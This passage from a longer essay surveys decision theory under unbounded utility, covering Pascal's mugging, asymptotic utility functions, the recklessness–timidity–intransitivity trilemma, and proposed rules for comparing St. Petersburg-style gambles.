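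We could extend the penalty to any hypothesis with large utilities, whoever controls them. Christiano replies that this would make such outcomes improbable but wouldn't determine what the agent prefers among gambles that include them. He compares the agent to someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whose preferences are incoherent even if B will never happen. The comparison is fair if the agent claims to have preferences about every possible gamble, but she can avoid the objection by ranking only gambles with finite expected utility, as Wakker allows.

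*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising way to justify refusing to hand Pascal's mugger one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The essay concedes that an agent whose probabilities fall as the stakes rise can still have reason to take some long shots.

### Choosing a different prior or a finite world

Another way to change the probabilities is to base them on more than program length. *Pascal's Mugging* discusses a penalty for programs that take a lot of time or memory to run. Simulating more people takes more computation, so the penalty can grow with the stakes. The penalty also violates de Blanc's assumption about lower bounds, since no program can compute in advance how long every other program will take. But Yudkowsky calls the idea a hack and doubts that explanations requiring more computation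 are less likely to be true. Tiny lights on a painted backdrop would take less computation than real galaxies, and he sees no reason to believe in the backdrop.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *You can’t have both unbounded utility functions, and meaningful expected utility comparisons* proposes choosing the prior to suit the utility function, so that utility always grows slowly enough for its expectation to exist. Expected utility would then stay finite whatever the agent learned, because evidence that had probability e beforehand can make a hypothesis at most 1/e times as likely, and so can multiply the expected absolute utility by at most 1/e.

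The participant who raised the original problem found this the most plausible way around it, but replied that Savage's acts would still include a St. Petersburg gamble whatever the prior. Wakker's axioms avoid this objection because they don't require the agent to rank that gamble. More troubling, the proposal would make beliefs depend on values. Two agents with the same evidence might have to disagree about how large the universe is because one of them cares more about large populations.

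Physics might also limit the number of possible outcomes. If a region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, and an agent can affect only a finite region before the universe runs down, then only finitely many outcomes are open to her, and any utility function on them is bounded. But this argument works only if she is completely certain of these limits. If she gives even a one-in-a-trillion chance to a physics without them, and her expected utility is infinite on that hypothesis, it is infinite overall. If she gives the hypothesis zero probability, no finite amount of evidence can raise that probability under the usual rule for updating beliefs. A finite limit also doesn't prevent the mugging if the limit is high enough, just as one of the power laws still had an enormous expected utility with a cap of 10¹⁰⁰.

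### Which agents the theorems reach

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid his conclusion. Besides bounding utility, we could consider fewer environments, let utility depend on more than perceptions, or use an uncomputable utility function. His example of an uncomputable function is the length of the shortest program that generates a given sequence of perceptions. This length has no upper limit, but suppose the ith program on the list has a probability proportional to 1/2ⁱ. Under a fixed computable policy, the perceptions it produces have a utility of at most about log₂ i plus a constant, so expected utility is finite.

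For the 2009 theorem to apply to a real agent, all of the following must hold:

- Its utility has no limit, and a program can identify histories with utility above any given level.
- Its utility depends only on what it perceives. De Blanc considers this questionable, since people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. Garrabrant's argument doesn't need this assumption.
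- It gives every computable environment a positive probability. People plainly don't do this, and no computer can consider them all. But Garrabrant's argument needs only one suitable gamble to have positive probability.
- Its probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they cannot shrink fast enough to offset the largest utilities.

AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, has the kind of beliefs that can make expected utility infinite, but its utility is bounded. In the version that *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes, each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is below 1, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ).

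Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to other utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous. They assume that only finitely many actions and perceptions are possible at each step, which makes every continuous utility function on endless histories bounded. If utility had no upper limit, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would have continuations with arbitrarily high utility, as would some second step after it, and so on. Following these steps forever would give a history with finite utility. But however many of its first steps we fixed, some histories that start with those steps would have utility above any given number, so utility would not be continuous at the original history.

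A robot with a digital camera and a few motors fits this description, so its utility could be unbounded only if its preferences were discontinuous. For example, it might value a history by the number of good days before the first bad one, and assign 0 to a history with no bad days. De Blanc's theorem applies here because a program can verify the utility once a bad day arrives, and there is no limit to how high that utility can be.

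A machine that considers only finitely many programs, each with a finite utility, always calculates a finite expected utility. This result may be of little use, because considering slightly more programs can add one with stakes large enough to reverse the machine's choice.

The agent who does not know her annual risk of death has infinite expected utility because she values each additional year equally and considers risks close to zero about as likely as any others. She is a more realistic example than any of de Blanc's agents because her case does not depend on a universal prior or on short programs that produce astronomical numbers. A single well-supported positive lower limit on her annual risk would make her expected utility finite.

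## Utility that levels off towards a limit

Asymptotic utility approaches a limit without reaching it. If the agent who was unsure of her annual risk of death had utility that leveled off in this way as her life got longer, her expected utility would be finite whatever she believed about the risk.

### Two asymptotic functions

Let x be an amount of some good, such as years of happy life. Two simple asymptotic functions are

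u(x) = x/(x + k) and u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

where k is a positive number. Both start at 0, always rise and never reach 1. The number k sets the scale. When x is much smaller than k, both functions are close to x/k, so utility is almost proportional to the amount. When x is much larger than k, further amounts add almost nothing.

| Amount | x/(x + k) | 1 − e^(−x/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01k | 0.0099 | 0.00995 |
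| k | 0.5 | 0.632 |
| 10k | 0.909 | 0.99995 |
| 100k | 0.990 | Below 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

The agent's choice depends on k. Suppose she has the first function and can take either 100 years of life for certain or an even chance of 1,000 years or none. If k is 100, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.45. If k is 1,000, the certain option has 0.09 and the gamble 0.25. She prefers the gamble when k is above 125.

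The number k also determines how small a chance of a huge prize she will accept in place of a sure amount. Because every prize has a utility below 1, a chance p of any prize is worth less than p to her, so she will never give up a sure amount x for a chance of u(x) or less. If k is a million, one year of life has a utility of about one in a million. She would give up that year for a slightly larger chance of a long enough life, but not for a smaller chance of a life of any length.

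If utility is x/k up to k and 1 from there on, the agent doesn't care whether she gets k or a thousand times k, and she won't take any risk to get more than k. With an asymptotic function such as x/(x + k), she always prefers more and will take a small enough risk to get it. No amount is best, as with the EverBetter Wine, but near the ceiling she has little left to gain. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay in defence of bounded utility, equates having a bounded utility function with having a maximum and a minimum utility. This is true of a ceiling that the agent can reach, but x/(x + k) is bounded and has no maximum.

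### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Both functions have diminishing returns, but so does log x, which has no ceiling. Utility levels off only if the value of extra units shrinks fast enough for their total to stay finite. When x is large, an extra unit adds about 1/x to log x and about k/x² to x/(x + k). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

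Utility that grows ever more slowly is easy to confuse with utility that approaches a limit. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) correctly points out that if utility is the square root of the number of happy lives, it is still unbounded, even though 100 times as many lives have only 10 times the utility. But Goodsell also attributes a finite upper limit on utility to Daniel Bernoulli, whose function was the logarithm, which has no upper limit.

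For any unbounded utility function, some gambles have no finite expected value. Log utility, for example, is unbounded, so it gives the St. Petersburg gamble no finite value if the prizes grow as fast as 2^(2ⁿ) dollars. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) trace the general point back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

An asymptotic function such as x/(x + k) gives the gamble a finite value even with the faster-growing prizes, which start with $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and about $4.3 billion. The value depends heavily on k. When k is 1,000, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.155 and is as good as $184 for certain. When k is 1,000,000, it is as good as about $71,000 for certain.

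### Why every expected utility becomes finite

Suppose utility always lies between −M and M, and the possible outcomes x₁, x₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Then

p₁|u(x₁)| + p₂|u(x₂)| + … ≤ M(p₁ + p₂ + …) = M.

The expected utility is therefore finite and doesn't depend on the order in which we add the terms. The Pasadena game can't arise, because its utility payoffs would eventually exceed the limits. Even an agent who uses Solomonoff induction has a finite expected utility for every option.

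Bounded utility also limits how much an agent can lose by overlooking hypotheses. If utility lies between 0 and 1, leaving out hypotheses with a total probability of one in a million changes an option's expected utility by at most one millionth. The machine that considered only finitely many programs had no such guarantee.

The agent's utility needs both an upper and a lower limit. If it levels off for good outcomes but falls without limit for bad ones, some gambles will still have an expected utility of −∞. The function x/(|x| + k) avoids this, since it approaches 1 as x rises and −1 as x falls.

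### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate a drawback of bounded utility with a person on her deathbed. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks favourable, so she keeps accepting. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, which had left her with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years.

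To shorten the calculation, suppose the chance falls faster, with each step multiplying the years by 10 and the chance by 0.99. After n steps she has a 0.99ⁿ chance of 10ⁿ years. If her utility is proportional to years, each step multiplies her expected utility by 9.9, and she accepts them all. After 1,000 steps her chance of getting anything is about 0.00004, and after 2,750 it is less than one in a trillion.

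An agent with utility x/(x + 10⁶) does better at first, but then becomes very cautious:

| Step | Years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.9415 | 0.4707 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9321 | 0.8473 |
| 8 | 100 million | 0.9227 | 0.9136 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 0.9135 | 0.9126 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

She stops after step 8, refusing ten times as many years because her chance of getting them would be 1% lower in relative terms. She would refuse any longer life at those odds, because 100 million years already has a utility of 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, and the extra utility wouldn't make up for the lower chance.

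Someone with log utility eventually stops too, but for a different reason. If her utility is the base-10 logarithm of 1 + x, it is almost exactly n after n steps, and she stops after step 99, when one more factor of ten no longer makes up for the lost 1%. But the devil can persuade her to continue by offering a larger prize, such as a life of 10²⁰⁰ years, which would roughly double her utility.

*The Lifespan Dilemma*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky based on an argument by Wei Dai, describes offers of this kind. Each offer extends a lifespan of L years to 10^L years but reduces the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value. If the lifespan starts at 10^(10¹⁰) years, the first offer raises its logarithm from 10¹⁰ to 10^(10¹⁰), so someone with log utility has no reason to refuse.

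### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive chance, however small, there is a finite payoff so large that the chance of it is better than the sure thing.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a slight reduction in probability, some slight reduction in the chance of some payoff is so bad that no increase in the payoff can make up for it.
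- Intransitivity: in some cases A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

To see why, suppose a theory is not timid. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight reduction in probability. We can start with any sure payoff and repeatedly lower its probability slightly, each time raising the payoff enough to make the new gamble better than the previous one. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff, however small its probability has become, so the theory is reckless.

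The reductions cannot shrink so quickly that the chance never falls below some level, because any probability has others close to it on both sides. Once the chance is near enough to such a level, one slight reduction brings it down to the level and another takes it below.

The proof doesn't assume expected utility. If we do assume it, preferences are transitive, and the theory is reckless when utility has no upper limit and timid when it has one. A sure payoff with utility v is worse than a chance p of a payoff with utility greater than v/p. If utility has no upper limit, such a payoff always exists.

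The Alignment Forum's entry *Lifespan Dilemma* suggests that we can escape the dilemma only by bounding utility or by no longer maximising expected utility, but the second option may not be enough. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, and values a chance p of a payoff at r(p) times its utility. If r(p) = p², a one-in-a-thousand chance gets a weight of one in a million, so a payoff with more than a million times the utility of a certain one still outweighs it. Beckstead and Thomas therefore find that this theory is also reckless unless utility is bounded.

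Ignoring very small probabilities prevents recklessness, but leads to an odd kind of timidity. Suppose one option has a probability just below the cut-off of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, and another has a probability just above the cut-off of creating one good life. The first option is then no better than the second.

An agent with intransitive preferences can accept every step and still prefer her first ticket to her last. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, someone with an 80% chance of a very long life pays a penny for the first offer and accepts all the later ones for free, which reduces his chance of survival to one in 10^1,000. He then pays another penny to get his original gamble back. He is two pennies poorer, and his preferences allow the same thing to happen again. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to accept intransitivity, but they say the problems with recklessness and timidity make it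 somewhat more credible.

Recklessness makes an agent obsessed with infinite payoffs. For any sure finite payoff, she prefers a tiny chance of some larger finite payoff, so she must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff, which is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that can use its resources to build a utopia or to look for a way of achieving an infinite payoff, which it is almost sure is impossible. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue unless they become certain that it will fail. A reckless agent also prefers some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes, which Savage's P7 forbids. Bounded expected utility avoids both problems.

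### What a ceiling does to large stakes

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity also affects very unlikely payoffs, though it is easiest to defend when the agent already has a good chance of something enormous. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change it to save 10,000 lives with a chance of 0.099 and 999 with a chance of 0.001, which seems much better. The next change raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998, and so on until the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with a chance of 0.099 and none with a chance of 0.001.

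If every change in a series is an improvement, transitivity makes the last version better than the first. A timid theory must deny, for some such series, that every change is an improvement. If saving x lives has utility x/(x + 10⁶), the agent accepts the first eleven changes and refuses the twelfth, which would save 900 trillion more people with probability 0.099 and one fewer person with probability 0.001.

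The shape of the function affects how soon such refusals begin. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, a coin toss gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. An alternative toss gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads but adds one second to the misery on tails. They suppose that the utility of 10¹⁰ years is extremely close to the limit, so the agent turns down the chance of a longer life to avoid risking the extra second.

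If the utility of x happy years is 1 − e^(−x/k), with k a million years, an agent with 10¹⁰ happy years ahead of her would refuse an extra second of misery in exchange for a much longer happy life. She would accept it if her utility were x/(x + k). Suppose a second of misery removes as much utility as the first second of happiness adds. At 10¹⁰ years, x/(x + k) is still about 0.0001 below its limit, which is as much as the first 100 years add. She starts to refuse only when the shorter life reaches about 3 × 10¹⁹ years, compared with about 31 million years for the exponential function. A defender of bounded utility can therefore postpone these refusals with a function that levels off more slowly, but can't avoid them.

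A ceiling on utility doesn't prevent agents from betting on long shots either, because the value of a benefit depends on the total it is added to. Suppose the historians of a utopia believe that its past was good. If they are right, total well-being is a billion units, but if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true, it is only 100,000. One policy adds a million units if the historians are right, and another adds 1,000 if the conspiracy theory is true. With k equal to a million, the gains in utility are about 0.000001 and 0.0008. The agent chooses the second policy if the conspiracy theory has more than about a one-in-830 chance of being true. If her utility were equal to the total, the chance would have to be more than 99.9%.

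A lower limit on utility is harder to accept. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a coin toss that creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives someone a lollipop on tails. If those lives already bring utility close to its lower limit, one more lollipop on tails can justify creating vastly more of them on heads. Beckstead and Thomas also find a lower limit especially implausible, because further years of suffering do not seem to become any less bad. But an agent without a lower limit may choose many years of suffering for certain over a tiny chance of vastly more, and her expected utility can again be −∞.

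### How high the ceiling should be

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that there is no good place to put the limit. A limit low enough to affect ordinary decisions makes the agent seem insensitive to large numbers, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference.

Both problems are severe when the good is the number of lives saved. With k equal to a million, the agent would rather save one billion people for certain than take a gamble with a 99.9% chance of saving eight billion and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody. This is because the certain option has a utility of 0.9990, while the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9989.

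Suppose k is 10²⁰, and a mugger has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being able to save any number of people he likes. If he promises to save enough of them, his offer is worth almost one trillionth of a unit of utility. Saving 100 million people for certain is worth about the same, so she would give up saving almost that many to accept his offer. If k were a million, his offer would be worth at most a millionth of a life.

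Kosonen makes the same point about Pascal's mugging. An agent with bounded utility always pays the mugger something for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. The limit prevents the mugger from getting everything at once, but he may still get it all over repeated visits.

The essay's author puts the limit far above humanity's realistic prospects, but not wildly above. This reduces both problems without removing either. For the agent to value each additional life almost equally across realistic numbers of lives, k must be much larger than those numbers. But then a small chance p of a sufficiently vast benefit is worth about pk lives, which can be large even if p is tiny.

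We could choose k to match the agent's preferences. Suppose she would give up 50 sure years for a chance of a huge prize only if that chance were above one in a thousand. Then 50/(50 + k) = 1/1,000, so k is 49,950. With this k, she would have to refuse any 1% reduction in her chance once she had about 4.9 million years at stake. If she wouldn't refuse, her utility doesn't follow this formula, though it may still have a limit.

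The best evidence for a limit in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* comes from introspection. When the author tries to imagine better and better utopias, the improvements seem to approach an optimum. By contrast, someone who cared only about the number of paper clips could always improve a world by adding more. Introspection is a reasonable way to examine one's values, but value may keep increasing beyond what we can imagine. People who would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000 would presumably also fail to notice the difference between two vast utopias.

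The commenter also worries about "utility death", in which an agent close to the limit cares less and less about anything new. This confuses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with enjoyment. Such an agent may enjoy her billionth year as much as her first, but she will accept hardly any risk to what she already has for another year.

### Valuing each life equally

Because utility is distinct from the good itself, an agent's utility can have a limit even if every life adds the same amount of good. The total good has no limit, but the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility approaches one asymptotically as the total grows. Such an agent is extremely averse to risk but ranks sure outcomes by their totals, as a total utilitarian would.

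An agent who combines bounded expected utility with total utilitarianism can choose something worse for everyone. Kosonen shows that this combination violates Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

Putting numbers into one of Goodsell's cases shows the conflict. A billion people are in danger, in 100 million groups of ten. We can save one randomly chosen person from each group, or toss a single coin and save everybody on heads and nobody on tails. The first option gives each person a 10% chance of survival and the coin gives each a 50% chance, so everyone is better off with the coin. But with k equal to a million, saving 100 million people has a utility of 0.990 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.4995, so an agent with this utility function would save one person from each group. If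 there were only one group of ten, the same agent would toss the coin.

She could reply that she objects only to staking everyone's life on a single coin toss. If we tossed a separate coin for each group, about half a billion people would almost certainly survive, and she would prefer that to saving 100 million. Many people would share her reluctance to accept an even chance that everybody dies. But this reply doesn't help with Goodsell's other example, adapted from McGee. There, so many people are already safe that a chance of one more chocolate bar outweighs an equal chance of saving a vast number of others.

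Ex Ante Pareto also causes trouble for people who reject bounded utility. Under a weaker principle, two gambles are equally good if they give each possible person the same chances of the same levels of well-being. Goodsell proves that even this principle conflicts with minimal assumptions about rational choice if there are infinitely many possible people, and therefore defends unbounded utility without relying on Pareto. But the principle is still hard to give up for a finite group like the billion people.

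### Whether preferences should change to suit the theory

Yudkowsky holds that a theory of choice has to accommodate an agent's preferences rather than require the agent to change them. On this view, someone who wants to live longer without limit shouldn't adopt a bounded utility function merely because it keeps expected utility finite. This seems right, at least in that a theory's convenience is not evidence that anyone's values level off.

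But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function summarises choices among gambles, and introspection doesn't reveal an existing one that the theory could damage. Someone who wants to accept each of the devil's offers but not to end up with the last ticket has no such function. She must change at least one preference before any utility function can describe her. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that to refuse the whole path she must refuse some particular step, and admits that the dilemma confuses him. One commenter advises her to pick a step arbitrarily, since human motivations are inconsistent. An agent who adopts x/(x + k) follows this advice, because k determines which step she refuses.

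The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for consistency. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that we can do without it, as people have for most of history. This is a sensible attitude to a formula that gives absurd results, but it is less helpful with the devil's tickets, because the three-way choice doesn't depend on expected utility or any other formula. A person without a theory must still accept or refuse each ticket, and her preferences will be reckless, timid or intransitive.

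Even a little doubt about whether value has a limit may commit someone to recklessness. Suppose she gives 99.9% of the weight to a bounded function and 0.1% to the number of good lives. The weighted sum has no upper limit, so, like a convinced total utilitarian, she will gamble on any chance, however tiny, if the prize is large enough, although she needs larger prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that her overall utility must be a weighted sum of this kind if she and each theory she takes seriously rank simple gambles by expected utility, and she follows the theories whenever they agree. She can avoid the result by acting only on the theory she finds most credible, but when that theory ranks two options equally, she must sometimes ignore another theory that ranks one of them higher.

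## Comparing gambles that have no finite expected utility

Someone whose utility has no ceiling still has to choose between gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. Philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so. Three comparisons make good tests, because in each of them one option seems better by exactly one unit:

- **Petrograd and St. Petersburg.** Both depend on the same coin, and Petrograd pays one unit more in every state.
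- **Altadena and Pasadena.** Altadena also pays one unit more in every state, but the payoffs of both games alternate between gains and losses.
- **Independent tickets.** An ordinary St. Petersburg ticket depends on one coin. A sweetened ticket depends on another and pays one unit more than the usual prize. The sweetened ticket has better prizes at the same chances, but one time in three it pays less than the ordinary one.

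### Relative expectation

In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles state by state instead of calculating a separate total for each. Suppose state i has probability pᵢ, and gambles f and g yield xᵢ and yᵢ there. The relative expectation of f over g is

REU(f, g) = p₁(u(x₁) − u(y₁)) + p₂(u(x₂) − u(y₂)) + …,

and f is at least as good as g exactly when this sum is zero or more. If both gambles have finite expected utilities, the sum is the difference between them, so the rule agrees with expected utility.

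Petrograd's relative expectation over St. Petersburg is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and so is Altadena's over Pasadena. The rule can also compare games when one pays less in some states and more in others, which statewise dominance can't do. If we lower the St. Petersburg prize of 2 by 1 and raise the prize of 4 by 4, the new game is better by −1/2 + 1 = 1/2.

The rule fails for the independent tickets. If the sweetened ticket's coin first lands heads on toss m and the ordinary ticket's coin on toss n, the difference is 2ᵐ + 1 − 2ⁿ. This averages −∞ over n for any fixed m and +∞ over m for any fixed n, so the total depends on how we group the states. If we count only the states in which both coins land heads within N tosses, the sum approaches 1 as N grows. If we allow 2N tosses for the sweetened ticket and N for the ordinary one, the sum grows without limit. Treating the two coins alike gives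 the intuitive answer, but Colyvan's formula doesn't require it.

The rule's verdict also depends on what would have happened under the option not taken. Goodsell imagines a St. Petersburg ticket and an otherwise identical one that uses a spare coin for the first toss. The agent keeps the original coin, so nobody tosses the spare. If the spare would have landed the same way as the original, the two tickets pay the same in every state and are equally good. If its result would have been independent of the original's, the difference between the payoffs has no expectation and the rule gives no verdict. It is odd that a comparison between tickets with identical prizes and chances should depend on a toss that never happens.

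One way to extend the rule is to treat the difference between two gambles as a gamble itself. Under a principle that Goodsell calls Addition Invariance, X is at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y, calculated state by state, is at least as good as getting nothing. The principle applies even when X − Y has no expectation, and it implies Savage's sure-thing principle. But it conflicts with the assumption that gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs are equally good, as Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's tickets showed. An agent who accepts Addition Invariance can treat any two of their three tickets as equally good, but not all three.

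Goodsell finds this unacceptable. Suppose an agent picks one of two tickets with the same prizes and chances, and her choice is independent of the coin tosses. If the tickets differ in value as news, learning which one she picked is good or bad news, even though it leaves the probability of every level of utility unchanged.

### Weak expectation

In 2008, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a rule that values gambles one at a time, based on the difference between two laws of large numbers. Under the strong law, the average payoff in an endless series of plays almost certainly settles at the expected value. Under the weak law, the average over a large enough fixed number of plays is very probably close to the expected value. For some gambles without an expected value, the average over a large enough fixed number of plays is still very probably close to a particular number, which Easwaran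 calls the gamble's weak expectation.

To find it, we cap gains at t and losses at −t and calculate the expected utility of the capped gamble. A weak expectation exists if two conditions hold:

- The capped expected utility approaches a limit as t grows.
- The chance of a payoff larger than t in either direction shrinks faster than 1/t.

The Pasadena game meets both conditions. Its payoffs never get smaller in size from one toss to the next, so raising the cap adds the terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … in order, and their sum approaches ln 2, about 0.693. For n ≥ 2, the chance of a payoff larger in size than 2ⁿ/n is 1/2ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives 1/n, which shrinks to zero, as the tail condition requires.

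This answers part of Nover and Hájek's objection that the tosses have no privileged order, because the value ln 2 now depends only on the payoffs and their chances. However, in an endless series of plays the average almost certainly never converges, because enormous payoffs keep shifting it.

Altadena has a weak expectation of about 1.693, which is 1 more than Pasadena's, so Easwaran's rule ranks Altadena higher. The rule also ranks Pasadena above a sure 0.5, which relative expectation can't do because the difference between Pasadena and any sure amount has no expectation. But neither Petrograd nor St. Petersburg has a finite weak expectation, so the rule can't rank one above the other, and it can't rank the independent tickets either.

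The condition on large payoffs also excludes other gambles, such as Bartha's Arroyo game, which pays 2, −3, 4, −5, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives the same series as the Pasadena game, but the chance of a payoff larger than t shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. Easwaran's later principal-value rule drops this condition.

Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne combined the two approaches in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they allow weak expectations to be infinite and allow a relative expectation to be an interval instead of a single number. St. Petersburg can then have infinite value while Petrograd is still better by 1. Intervals help when a sum does not converge to a single value. If the difference in value between one gamble and another ranges from 1 to 2, the first is better, but a range from −1 to 2 leaves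 it unclear which is better because it includes both negative and positive values.

The independent tickets are still difficult for this combination because the difference between their payoffs has no weak expectation. The chance that the payoffs differ by more than t shrinks only about as fast as 1/t. Lauwers and Vallentyne also deny that gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs must be equally good.

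### Sorting outcomes from worst to best

Christopher Meacham's difference minimizing theory, published in 2019, keeps relative expectation but changes which outcomes it compares. It sorts each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and takes the differences between corresponding outcomes. The ordinary ticket pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The sweetened ticket pays 3, 5, 9, and so on with the same probabilities. Each difference is 1, so the sweetened ticket is better by 1, even though the tickets depend on different coins.

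Sorting also gives Petrograd an advantage of 1 over St. Petersburg, and Altadena an advantage of 1 over Pasadena. Sorting doesn't help compare Pasadena with a sure amount, because the sorted differences still include infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses. Meacham accepts that some pairs of gambles are incomparable.

His theory satisfies stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each level of utility is at least as great, and its chance of reaching some level is greater. Unlike statewise dominance, this doesn't require the dominating gamble to pay at least as much in every state. The sweetened ticket has the same chance of paying at least 2ⁿ + 1 as the ordinary ticket has of paying at least 2ⁿ, so it dominates.

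Stochastic dominance alone settles all three tests without adding up anything infinite, but it leaves many easy comparisons open. For example, it cannot rank a sure 1 against an even chance of 3 or nothing, or the St. Petersburg game against the version in which the prize of 2 becomes 1 and the prize of 4 becomes 8.

As Goodsell points out, comparisons between separate St. Petersburg tickets are also extremely sensitive to the coins' biases. If a coin lands tails with probability 0.499, its ticket has an expected utility of only 501. If the probability is 0.501, the ticket is better than a fair one by more than any finite amount. The extra unit on the sweetened ticket therefore decides the comparison only if the agent knows that the coins have exactly the same bias, which a person holding two real coins would never know.

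### Decision Theory Unbound

In "Decision Theory Unbound", a chapter of his thesis, Goodsell starts from axioms instead of a formula. They require preferences to be complete and transitive and to satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Utilities are unbounded real numbers, and any assignment of outcomes to the results of an endless series of coin tosses counts as a gamble. The axioms imply that simple gambles are ranked by expected utility. Stochastic dominance also settles all three test pairs.

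Goodsell gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, so his axioms allow the predictable changes of mind for which Russell and Isaacs criticised Lin.

Many plausible principles conflict with unbounded utility, but Goodsell proves that the remaining ones are consistent with each other. He caps gains and losses at t, as before, and ranks X at least as high as Y if X's capped expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every t beyond some point. This ranking satisfies every axiom except completeness.

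The ranking is incomplete. For example, suppose Baker's alternating game has its signs reversed, so that it pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on with the usual probabilities. As the cap rises, the game's capped expected utility keeps moving between −2/3 and −1/3. The ranking therefore places the game above a sure −1 and below a sure 0, but doesn't order it relative to a sure −1/2.

Goodsell fills such gaps with a free ultrafilter, the device that Ord used for endless streams, and credits Lauwers with the strategy. The proof shows that a complete ranking is possible, but nobody can write one down. The axioms require the agent to have a preference between every two gambles but don't specify which.

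They also don't quite imply expected utility for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. For example, every capped version of the gamble that pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ is worth less than the gamble's expected utility of 2, so the capping method ranks the gamble below a sure 2, although above any smaller sure amount. Goodsell thinks we should be wary of requiring such gambles to be worth exactly their expected utility, since the natural argument for this relies on the Countable Sure Thing Principle. A continuity condition weaker than that principle would be enough. It requires preferences to hold in the limit when the expected difference between gambles shrinks to zero. That seems a small addition, because the capping method undervalues these gambles by less than any positive amount of utility.

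### What symmetry adds

Goodsell also considers symmetry principles. Adding the same amount to every payoff of two gambles, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, should not change which gamble is better. Reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse the ranking.

These symmetry principles don't follow from the fact that the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary. Changing the zero and unit only gives the same outcomes new numbers, whereas the symmetry principles compare gambles over different outcomes. Goodsell shows that the principles are consistent with his other axioms but don't follow from them.

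They give the alternating game a value of exactly −1/2. Half the time the game pays −2, and otherwise it pays −2 times the payoff of a fresh copy of itself. Suppose the game were better than a sure −1/2. By symmetry, −2 times the game would be worse than a sure 1. The whole game would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2, a contradiction. The same argument shows that the game can't be worse than a sure −1/2, so the two are equally good.

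If we add the continuity condition, the Pasadena and Arroyo games are each worth exactly ln 2. It also makes relative expectation a theorem. Because only chances matter in this theory, we can match up the states of two gambles in any way that preserves the chances of each. If the difference in their utilities has an expectation under some matching, that expectation ranks the gambles. The independent tickets then differ in value by exactly 1, as they do in Meacham's theory.

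Doubling every prize in a gamble does not always make it twice as good. An ordinary St. Petersburg ticket gives an even chance of 2 or the prize from a doubled ticket, so it is better than an even chance of nothing or the doubled ticket. If doubling the prizes made the ticket twice as good, these two gambles would be equally good. If we represent the value of the ordinary ticket by a number V and average values over gambles in the usual way, the doubled ticket must be worth 2V − 2.

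### Hyperreal expectations

Ord does assign such numbers. He extends his hyperreal sums to gambles by multiplying each level of utility by its probability and adding the results up to the infinite level ω. In the St. Petersburg game, every prize contributes 1 to the sum. Only 19 prizes have a utility of one million or less, so the sum up to that level is 19. In general, the sum up to level N is log₂ N rounded down, and the whole gamble is worth log₂ ω rounded down.

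Adding by coin toss gives a different answer. The first million tosses contribute one million, so the sum up to toss ω is ω. But the value then depends on irrelevant details of the game. If we ignore the first toss and start with the second, the prizes and their chances stay the same, but the sum falls to ω − 1. Ord therefore adds by utility level.

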